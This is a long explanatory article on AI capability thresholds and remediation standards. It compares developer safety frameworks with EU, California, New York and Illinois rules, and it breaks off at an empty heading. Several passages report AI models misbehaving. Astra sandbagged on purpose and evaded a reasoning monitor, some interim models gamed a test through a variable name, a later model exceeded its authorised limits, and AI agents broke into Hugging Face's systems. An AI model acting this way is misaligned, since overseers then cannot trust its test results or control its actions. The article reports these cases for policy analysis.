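# Who should define AI capability thresholds and the standards for fixing what they reveal: developers, regulators or both

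## What are capability thresholds and remediation standards?

Capability thresholds and remediation standards are rules for handling AI models that may have become dangerous. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, such as being able to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, at which a model requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from an ability, such as filtering the model's outputs, limiting access, or protecting the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. If a model crosses a threshold or a safeguard fails, the remediation standard is the test a fix must pass before training, release or access may continue.

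Developers, the companies that train the most advanced ("frontier") models, wrote the first of these definitions in published documents called safety frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California law now require the developers they cover to keep such a document (Zhu 2026, *Silent Revision*), but both leave each developer to set its own thresholds. People disagree about whether developers should keep writing the definitions or whether regulators (public authorities with legal power over developers) should write them. Some of the confusion arises because people use the word "threshold" for several different things.

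### Compute, risk and capability

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), that lawmakers use to decide which models a rule covers. Without any mention of biology, such a rule could cover a model that might help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Anyone with the training records can check such a number, but it is a crude measure of danger. A small model trained on the right biological data could fall below the threshold, while a huge one with no talent for laboratory work exceeds it. *Thresholds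 for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, likewise treats compute as at best a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look.

A risk threshold limits the harm itself, expressed as likelihood and severity. For the pathogen case, it might allow at most a one-in-10,000 chance per year that releasing the model leads to an attack that kills over a thousand people. Aviation regulators use this kind of threshold when they limit catastrophic failures per flight hour. The Frontier Model Forum points out that they can do so because they have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail. Nobody has comparable data on attacks planned with the help of an AI model.

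A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that access to the model must significantly raise someone's power to do severe harm relative to the tools they already have. Without that comparison, a model that recited a public textbook would count as dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that capability thresholds are practical because testers can evaluate a model's abilities more easily than its risk, but concedes that ability is an imperfect proxy for risk. The same ability is much less dangerous behind a good filter than in a file anyone can download. Developers have mostly accepted this compromise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found capability thresholds in nine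 of the twelve published frameworks it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### The if-then form

A capability threshold is the "if" half of a rule that says if a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place. For example, if a model can enable a novice to make a working pathogen, the developer must have a filter that blocks this help and must secure the weights against theft before releasing the model. Zhu credits Karnofsky with describing safety frameworks as "if-then commitments". Part of their appeal is that people who disagree about whether or when a dangerous ability will arrive can still agree to the same commitment, because the safeguards are required only once a model has that ability.

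Some thresholds have no corresponding remediation standard. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a 2024 study that gave 166 experts a set of definitions, defines a "red line" as an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. It also notes that some practitioners use "capability threshold" to mean an ability paired with its safeguard, while others mean only the ability. The narrower sense is more useful for asking who should decide, because a regulator can name a dangerous ability without specifying what protection against it would be sufficient.

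### Why the fix is a separate question

Someone has to decide when a problem has been fixed, because the capability threshold doesn't determine that. Similarly, a smoke alarm's setting determines when people leave a building but doesn't help them judge when they can go back in.

The two judgements also need different evidence. Testing against a capability threshold measures what the model can do with its protections off, while testing a fix checks whether those protections hold under attack. A model can remain above the threshold throughout its use and still be acceptable to run if its safeguards keep working, but repeating the capability test would not show whether they do.

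Experts agree much less on this part. Most of those Schuett and colleagues surveyed agreed that a developer should disclose a breach publicly and inform key stakeholders, but they did not agree on what else it should do. Recent calls for a pause in frontier development have the same gap. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have all backed a pause in principle, on heavy conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's periodic grading of developers, objects that the proposals don't specify what would trigger the pause, what would lift it or who would rule on either. The trigger would be a threshold, and the condition for lifting the pause would be a remediation standard, which does not yet exist.

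### Seven decisions

"Defining" a threshold and the standard for fixing what it reveals takes at least seven decisions, and different parties could take them:

1. Which harms count.
2. How much risk of those harms is tolerable.
3. Which capability stands for that risk.
4. Which test detects the capability.
5. Which safeguard the capability calls for.
6. What evidence shows that a safeguard or a fix works.
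7. Who may revise the other six answers, and by what procedure.

Suppose a developer is about to finish a model called Larch. Larch and all its figures are invented.

The developer first chooses which harms to cover. It includes deliberate biological attacks but leaves out accidents in legitimate laboratories that use Larch for research. An omitted harm gets no threshold and probably no test. In the frameworks that METR compared, biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common concerns, while only some developers evaluate persuasion or a model's ability to copy itself across servers.

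The developer then sets the tolerable risk at the limit mentioned earlier, which allows Larch to add at most a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills over a thousand people. Some writers want a regulator to set this number because it is a judgement about how much risk strangers should have to accept, which experiments can't determine.

Turning that limit into a capability threshold requires a model of the risk. Suppose specialists guess that fifty people a year want to mount such an attack and have some basic training in biology, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of success without Larch. An added risk of one in 10,000 then lets each person's chance rise from one in a million to three in a million, so the threshold is the point at which Larch triples a novice's chance of success. If the specialists had guessed five hundred people, the same limit would have let each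 person's chance rise by only a fifth. The threshold therefore depends heavily on a guess about how many such people there are. Real thresholds seldom come with this kind of arithmetic. OpenAI's biological threshold, as METR quotes it, refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices and gives no figure, and Microsoft's framework defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young. The Future of Life Institute wants several developers to replace such wording with measurable limits.

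No trial could detect a chance of one in a million, and no one would let volunteers make the pathogen, so the developer tests Larch with a harmless laboratory procedure that calls for similar skills. Sixty novices attempt it with the internet alone and sixty with the internet and Larch. Four succeed in the first group and fifteen in the second, which is 3.75 times as many. That puts Larch over the threshold, but with groups this small the true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between about 1.3 and 11. Someone needs to decide beforehand whether such uncertainty counts for or against the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers' frameworks differ in how much of a buffer they leave between test results and thresholds. Testers also have to draw out everything the model can do, a step called elicitation. Otherwise, a copy of Larch that refuses questions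 about pathogens will score as harmless, even though someone could later remove the refusals.

The developer treats the threshold as crossed, so it filters answers about work with pathogens and tightens the security around Larch's weights. It could have limited the biology functions to vetted scientists instead. The filter also affects people outside the company, since one strict enough to stop the novice will turn away some vaccine researchers.

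Two months after release, a student discovers that questions written as dialogue for a play get past the filter, and the developer patches it. A weak standard for the patch would require only that the student's trick no longer works. A stricter one might keep the biology functions switched off until testers who have never seen the patch have spent two hundred hours looking for any way around it and failed. Choosing the standard is a separate job from judging the results. The judge could be the developer, a regulator, a government evaluator (a public testing institute without legal power over developers) or an independent verifier (an outside body that checks a developer's claims or safeguards).

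A year later the developer concludes that a threefold increase was too cautious a threshold and proposes a tenfold one. If it can make that change alone, its earlier answers bind it only as long as it agrees with them. A developer can have honest reasons to revise, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects thresholds to move as society adapts to more capable AI. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023. But Zhu followed individual commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed one.

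When a threshold is set matters as well as who sets it. Lead time is the period between when a definition is set and when the first model meets it. If someone had set Larch's threshold in January and Larch had crossed it in October, the developer and everyone else would have had nine months to build and test a filter. A threshold written in November would have given them no lead time. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that biological and advanced cyber risks may take considerable time and resources to address before a model is released. Lead time is harder to get with an external definition, one written by someone other than the developer it binds, because an outsider may learn late what a model can do. One answer is a provisional threshold, which is adopted early so that preparation can begin and is expected to be revised.

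### From the first frameworks to the present count

METR introduced the idea of such a framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. The British government adopted the same approach under the name "responsible capability scaling". Its guidance, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, describes developers specifying risk thresholds in advance and committing to particular mitigations. By the middle of 2024, three developers had published policies of this kind, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

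The larger push came from the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are voluntary. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It would continue developing or deploying a model only if it judged the remaining risk to be below those thresholds, and in the extreme case it would not develop the model at all. It would also publicly explain any change in its approach.

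Nearly all of the seven decisions therefore stayed with the developers. Governments had an advisory role, since companies were to define thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". The signatories accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold, but the commitments do not name a body with the power to decide whether a breach had occurred.

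Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhu again counted twelve developers in September 2026. Their frameworks had by then gone through 43 versions, including files that a developer had replaced without changing the version number. Of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had no published framework, and the institute advised Mistral to publish a full one.

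## How do developers set their own thresholds, and do they keep to them?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is one of the easier frameworks to follow from the wording of a threshold to a decision about a real model, because the company also publishes its test results. It covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, for models that make an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and a Critical threshold, for models that create an unprecedented one. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition specifies how bad an outcome must be but not how likely. OpenAI commits to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no figure for what is sufficient.

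### The wording, and the people who apply it

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the subject, meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it could engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse and must protect the weights. A Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified which protections would be sufficient at that level.

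Whether help counts as meaningful depends on what the novice could have done without it. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* compares it with the tools people already have, which presumably include last year's models. If each model adds a little to the one before, a comparison with existing tools might never show a large jump, whereas a comparison with 2021 adds up the small gains. The weakness of a fixed date is that a model could far exceed the 2021 baseline and still add nothing to what free models now offer.

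OpenAI deals with that weakness in a separate clause, under which it may lower its own safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must announce the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the competitor.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without waiting for its recommendation. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outsiders have no vote, but OpenAI takes advice "where appropriate" from independent experts, the Frontier Model Forum and the US government when it chooses which risks to track, and it may ask outside testers to check its results.

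Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to have a similar structure. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the first version matched levels of capability to required protections, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry, then covers a safety roadmap, risk reports and a procedure for external review of those reports. Its notes on the AI Safety Levels are in an appendix. Readers of OpenAI's framework can look for a threshold and ask whether a model has crossed it, while readers of an Anthropic risk report have to judge an argument. An argument can take in more evidence than a single threshold but is harder to compare from one model to the next.

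### How a test result becomes a level

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the Astra model released in September 2026, shows how much judgement it takes to turn a threshold about novices into a test score. OpenAI hypothesises that most novices could not make a weapon because they lack practical laboratory skill, especially the ability to work out why a procedure has failed. It therefore tests the model on laboratory troubleshooting and compares its scores with those of experts. On three of the four tests, the threshold is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. On the fourth, which covers tacit knowledge that laboratory workers rarely write down, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would earn.

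Astra's results depend partly on how OpenAI counts the questions that the model refused to answer.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score, refusals counted as failures | Astra's score, refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
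| Errors in unpublished procedures (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

On the tacit knowledge test, this choice moves Astra from below the threshold to above it. Its raw score was 38 correct answers, short of the 48 it needed. OpenAI then counted every refusal, and every cautious answer that withheld some of the information, as correct, which added 16 and brought the total to 54. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a refusal does not show that the ability is missing, as with the invented Larch. If refusals counted as failures, a developer could lower its model's danger rating by training the model to refuse.

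Still, Astra would probably not have got all 16 refused questions right, and OpenAI chose the method that makes the model look most dangerous. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. By that method Astra would have 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still over the threshold. If Astra had guessed among the four choices on each refused question, it would have got about four more right and scored 70%, which is under the threshold. The right method depends on whether the refused questions were harder than the rest, and we can't tell that from the scores.

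The choice probably did not decide Astra's overall rating, because Astra exceeded the thresholds on two other tests either way. OpenAI rated the model High as a precaution and said that laboratory studies might change its mind. The cautious method could easily mislead anyone using the adjusted scores to compare models over time. Astra refused more often than earlier models, so some of its adjusted scores jumped, and OpenAI attributes most of that jump to safety training, not greater ability.

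The Critical thresholds in biology are provisional. Three of the four tests are new, and OpenAI set their thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. In one, the model predicts how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells that carry a receptor protein from various mammals. The threshold is 0.75, and Astra's best score was 0.45. Refusals were less of a problem here because OpenAI also tested a version of the model that it had trained not to refuse. OpenAI is retiring an older test after discovering, among other flaws, that some interim versions of the model had worked out the number of right answers from the name of a variable in the test environment.

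All these tests assume that a model performs as well as it can. Astra's accuracy on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI instructed it to underperform. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of those made by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not claim that Astra held back in the real tests, but it concluded that it would probably be unable to catch a model that did.

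### From High to Critical in cybersecurity

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by running a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many strongly defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a strongly defended target given only a broad goal. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review of the 2025 text, welcomed the clearer structure but complained that the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, which made the framework a weak commitment.

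Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold, and on 5 February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as the first that had. Its definition of High dated from April 2025, almost ten months earlier.

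Six months later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that after several days of evaluations the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September, and OpenAI released the model two days later.

The evidence for the designation was strong but not uniform. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's core, and let it work without advice. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and it took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It successfully attacked the operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware.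 Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had described the threshold as extremely high, but OpenAI still placed Astra over it and accepted delays and extra safeguards as a result. OpenAI could have argued against this by citing Irregular's result, or by questioning whether a browser and an operating system amount to "many" systems. Its decision counts in favour of letting developers assess themselves.

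It is less clear whether the release met the framework's own requirements. The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The leadership, informed by the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, judged that Astra's safeguards did, so OpenAI followed the procedure.

It is less clear whether OpenAI kept to the halt clause. Read strictly, the clause required OpenAI to stop all work on Astra on 7 August and resume only once it had specified a Critical standard. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes some training and evaluation of Astra continuing under new security requirements while a significant amount of other work stayed on hold. Read leniently, those requirements counted as the Critical standard. The clause had arguably not taken effect yet either,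 because OpenAI had not declared Astra Critical, only failed to rule it out. The lenient reading is defensible, but it lets a developer postpone a halt by delaying the declaration that a model is Critical.

The timing of the framework's revision is harder to defend. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and that version gives examples of safeguards only for High models. On 18 August it acknowledged that it needed to go beyond the current framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. Astra came out sixteen days after the acknowledgement, apparently still under the 2025 text. OpenAI was therefore working out what Critical safeguards should be in the same weeks that it was deciding whether Astra had them, and outsiders had no earlier standard to compare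 the release with.

The safeguards were substantial. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick a model into helping hackers, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitoring system reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI limited the most advanced security work to a small group of testers, and planned to add other vetted defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that these measures may interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

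OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that some risk remained, because Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. A regulator might have accepted this balance of protection, inconvenience and remaining risk, or wanted a different one. OpenAI has since released a second model at the Critical level, GPT-6 Cyber, but only to vetted customers (NDTV, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*).

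### A pledge dropped and a model withheld

Anthropic made an unusually clear promise to pause and later withdrew it. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

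Anthropic gave several reasons. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* quotes the company as saying that it had found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected. According to a summary of the announcement in MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic also said that regulation was moving slowly and that a single company could hardly meet the demands of the highest safety levels alone.

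Ambiguity is a problem for anyone who writes thresholds, including a regulator. Anthropic's other two reasons for dropping its promise concern the effects of acting alone. A developer that stops while its competitors carry on may lose its position without making anyone safer, and a rule that covered all of them would remove much of that difficulty. Anthropic's reasons therefore support outside rules more than they support leaving developers to set their own.

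Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 2 April. It clarifies that the company remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, which Anthropic says was already true of version 3.0. That freedom protects other people only if the company chooses to use it. The policy is also likely to change again, since five of the nine versions that METR lists date from 2026.

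Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later cited the model as an example of one the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and acknowledged that such requirements slow its releases.

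This is better evidence of restraint than a written pledge, because OpenAI gave up something it had already planned to sell. But it is a single case, and it came two months after agents running on OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, when OpenAI had unusual reasons to be careful. The Preparedness Framework also does not include the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. It discusses safeguards against models that exceed their instructions, but contains no figure for how reliably a model must stay within those instructions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the framework how far short the model fell.

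### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how developers identify, analyse and respond to risks, and who oversees the work. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could improve a good deal by adopting practices that others already use.

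The gap was widest in governance, where the developers' best practices combined scored 75% and the median developer scored 20%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and most scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk. Companies in other industries have had such arrangements for decades, so the immaturity of AI science is a poor excuse for lacking them. It is a better excuse in risk analysis, where even the combined best practices scored only 39%.

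No developer reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues argue that a developer that states no tolerance still implies one through the safeguards it chooses, but that outsiders then have difficulty examining it. Such a developer also has no definite tolerance for a regulator to comment on. Many frameworks are similarly vague about the decision to pause, using phrases such as "may consider", and several, including OpenAI's, measure risk relative to competitors. If every developer may relax its standards when another does, standards could fall across the industry without anyone having decided to lower them.

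The benchmark behind these scores comes from industries with decades of accidents to learn from, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low marks may be natural in a young field. They also scored what the documents promise, which may differ from what companies do. Neither withholding GPT-6.1 Astra nor breaking a promise would have changed OpenAI's score. The study also predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Even so, the low scores fit with Zhu's finding that most changes to individual commitments weakened or removed them. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as tools for companies' own risk management than as a way for others to hold companies to account.

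That matters more now that legislators have built on these documents. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. OpenAI (2026) has responded by publishing a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its official framework under the California law and its public summary under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go further than the law requires. OpenAI may therefore risk only its reputation if it breaks a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

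The Frontier Model Forum has tried to bring its members' thresholds closer together. Its reports describe the elements that frameworks share and compare the uses of compute, risk and capability thresholds. This has given developers a common vocabulary, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that they worry about much the same dangers. But their thresholds still differ. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for example, use different baselines. Developers may agree sooner on narrower matters of measurement. OpenAI reports that it is working with industry partners on a shared scale for rating jailbreaks, the prompts that get round a model's refusals. With such a scale, two developers could at least agree on how serious a failure was, even if they disagreed about what to do next.

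## What do governments already define?

Governments have mostly defined which companies and harms their rules cover. They have left developers to decide how capable a model must be before it needs protection, what protection is enough and when a problem counts as fixed. The main exception is a US executive order of June 2026, which tells an intelligence agency to set a threshold for hacking ability and makes the tests classified.

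### The European Union

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk". The Act's definition, reproduced by the regulatory consultancy Emergo by UL, covers risks specific to a model's high-impact capabilities that could significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, security, rights or society as a whole. That wording is too broad to test a model against, so the Act also presumes systemic risk in any model above a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission then judges what the model can do, but only to decide whether the strictest duties apply.

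The compute threshold may not stay useful for long. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led its drafting said they had assumed 5 to 15 companies would fall under the rules. Estimates suggest hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. The experts asked the Commission to consider updating the figure, making it easier for developers to contest, or adding measures of capability.

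The chapter is part of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A developer can sign the code to show that it meets the Act's requirements, although signing is not conclusive proof. The code settles most of the first of the seven decisions. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other risks.

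The developer divides each of the four risks into tiers, which must be measurable and based on what the model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the developer's current model. The developer chooses where each tier begins and how much risk is acceptable, and justifies both choices in its safety framework. It must also leave a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later gains in ability and attackers getting round safeguards. Under the code, the developer of the invented model Larch would have to account for uncertainty when comparing its trial result with its threshold, but it would still decide how wide a margin was appropriate.

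A signatory must also describe, at least in outline, the safeguards it would need at every tier, including the one it has not yet reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework left the Critical safeguards for later, so it would not have met this requirement by itself, though OpenAI's official summary under the code is a different document. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached, for instance as a range of dates. This is an unusually direct attempt to secure lead time, but an outline of future safeguards may lack the detail needed to build them.

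If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must deal with it before going ahead. It may have to restrict or withdraw the model, and it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The repeated assessment is the code's remediation standard, and the developer applies it using its own criteria. Safeguards must also be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as attempts to trick the model into answering. A patch that blocked only the trick the student used to get around Larch's filter would be hard to defend under this wording. But the developer would have no guidance on whether to spend twenty hours or two hundred looking for other tricks.

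The code's rules on incidents leave a similar gap, because they set no test for when an incident is resolved. A signatory must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a cybersecurity breach. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

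CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees an advantage in making developers set their criteria in advance, because they cannot then adjust their tolerance to suit a release. The protection is probably weaker than CSET suggests, because a developer must confirm its framework at least two weeks before release but may update it whenever it has reason to. If Larch's trial ended a month before its release, the developer would have time to raise the threshold from threefold to tenfold and record its reasons. But it would have to send the new version to the AI Office within five business days, and the office could question it.

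The EU AI Office has more say over developers' choices than any American regulator. Around the time of a model's release, it receives the test results and a report explaining why the developer considers the risk acceptable and what would undermine that explanation. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that, since August 2026, the office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, those measures can include new safeguards or withdrawal of the model, and the Commission can make a developer's proposed fixes legally binding. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

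Martino Lena objects that the office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to count Astra's refusals as successes, which no rule required the company to present as a judgement call. The code does require developers to describe how they scored their tests, so the office could find such a choice and ask about it if its staff had the time and skill to notice. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the code wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier.

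### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, also makes developers write safety frameworks, but gives the state less power to object to them. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings, a research institute, estimates that five to eight companies qualify. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed.

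The legislature did define the harm in some detail. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or an act equivalent to a serious crime, without meaningful human oversight;
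- evaded the control of its developer or user.

These figures are far lower than those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so a developer that set its thresholds for harm on OpenAI's scale may need lower ones for California.

The legislature did not specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material", so it only partly made the second decision. The definition also apparently excludes cyberattacks in which a criminal directs the model through each step, because the model would not be acting without human oversight. Yet help for human attackers is one of the main dangers that OpenAI's High threshold covers.

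Developers make most of the remaining decisions. Each large developer must publish and comply with a framework describing how it defines its capability thresholds, applies safeguards and responds to incidents. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This gives voluntary promises legal force, but how much depends on their wording. If Larch's developer had promised a filter for any model that tripled a novice's chance of success, a court could compare that promise with the results of the trial. A court would find it much harder to judge a promise of appropriate measures for models that give meaningful help.

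The developer can also rewrite the promise, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification. The public may therefore learn of a weaker threshold several weeks after the developer adopted it. State officials must review the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year, because these determine whom the law covers. They don't have to review its other definitions or the thresholds in the frameworks.

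SB 53 does little to regulate repairs. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, even if nobody is injured, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The office reviews the reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a fix or to rule that one has worked.

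New York's RAISE Act now copies most of these provisions. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the two states use the same compute and revenue figures, the same definition of catastrophic risk and identical requirements for frameworks. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement every two years to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This is closer to registration than to a licence, because the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts.

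The more important difference may be a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that has broad power to make rules and can demand further reporting or publication. The office could perhaps make developers publish the figures behind their thresholds. Imposing its own figures would be harder, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states transparency as its aim and leaves safety partly to developers' "due care".

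Illinois's law, SB 315, adds annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute defends this approach, arguing that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

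Audits make it harder for a developer to break a promise unnoticed, but they are less useful if the promise is too weak. An auditor could confirm that Larch's developer had run its trial, found that Larch crossed the threshold, and installed a filter as promised. The developer would get a clean report even if the student's trick still worked.

### A classified threshold for hacking

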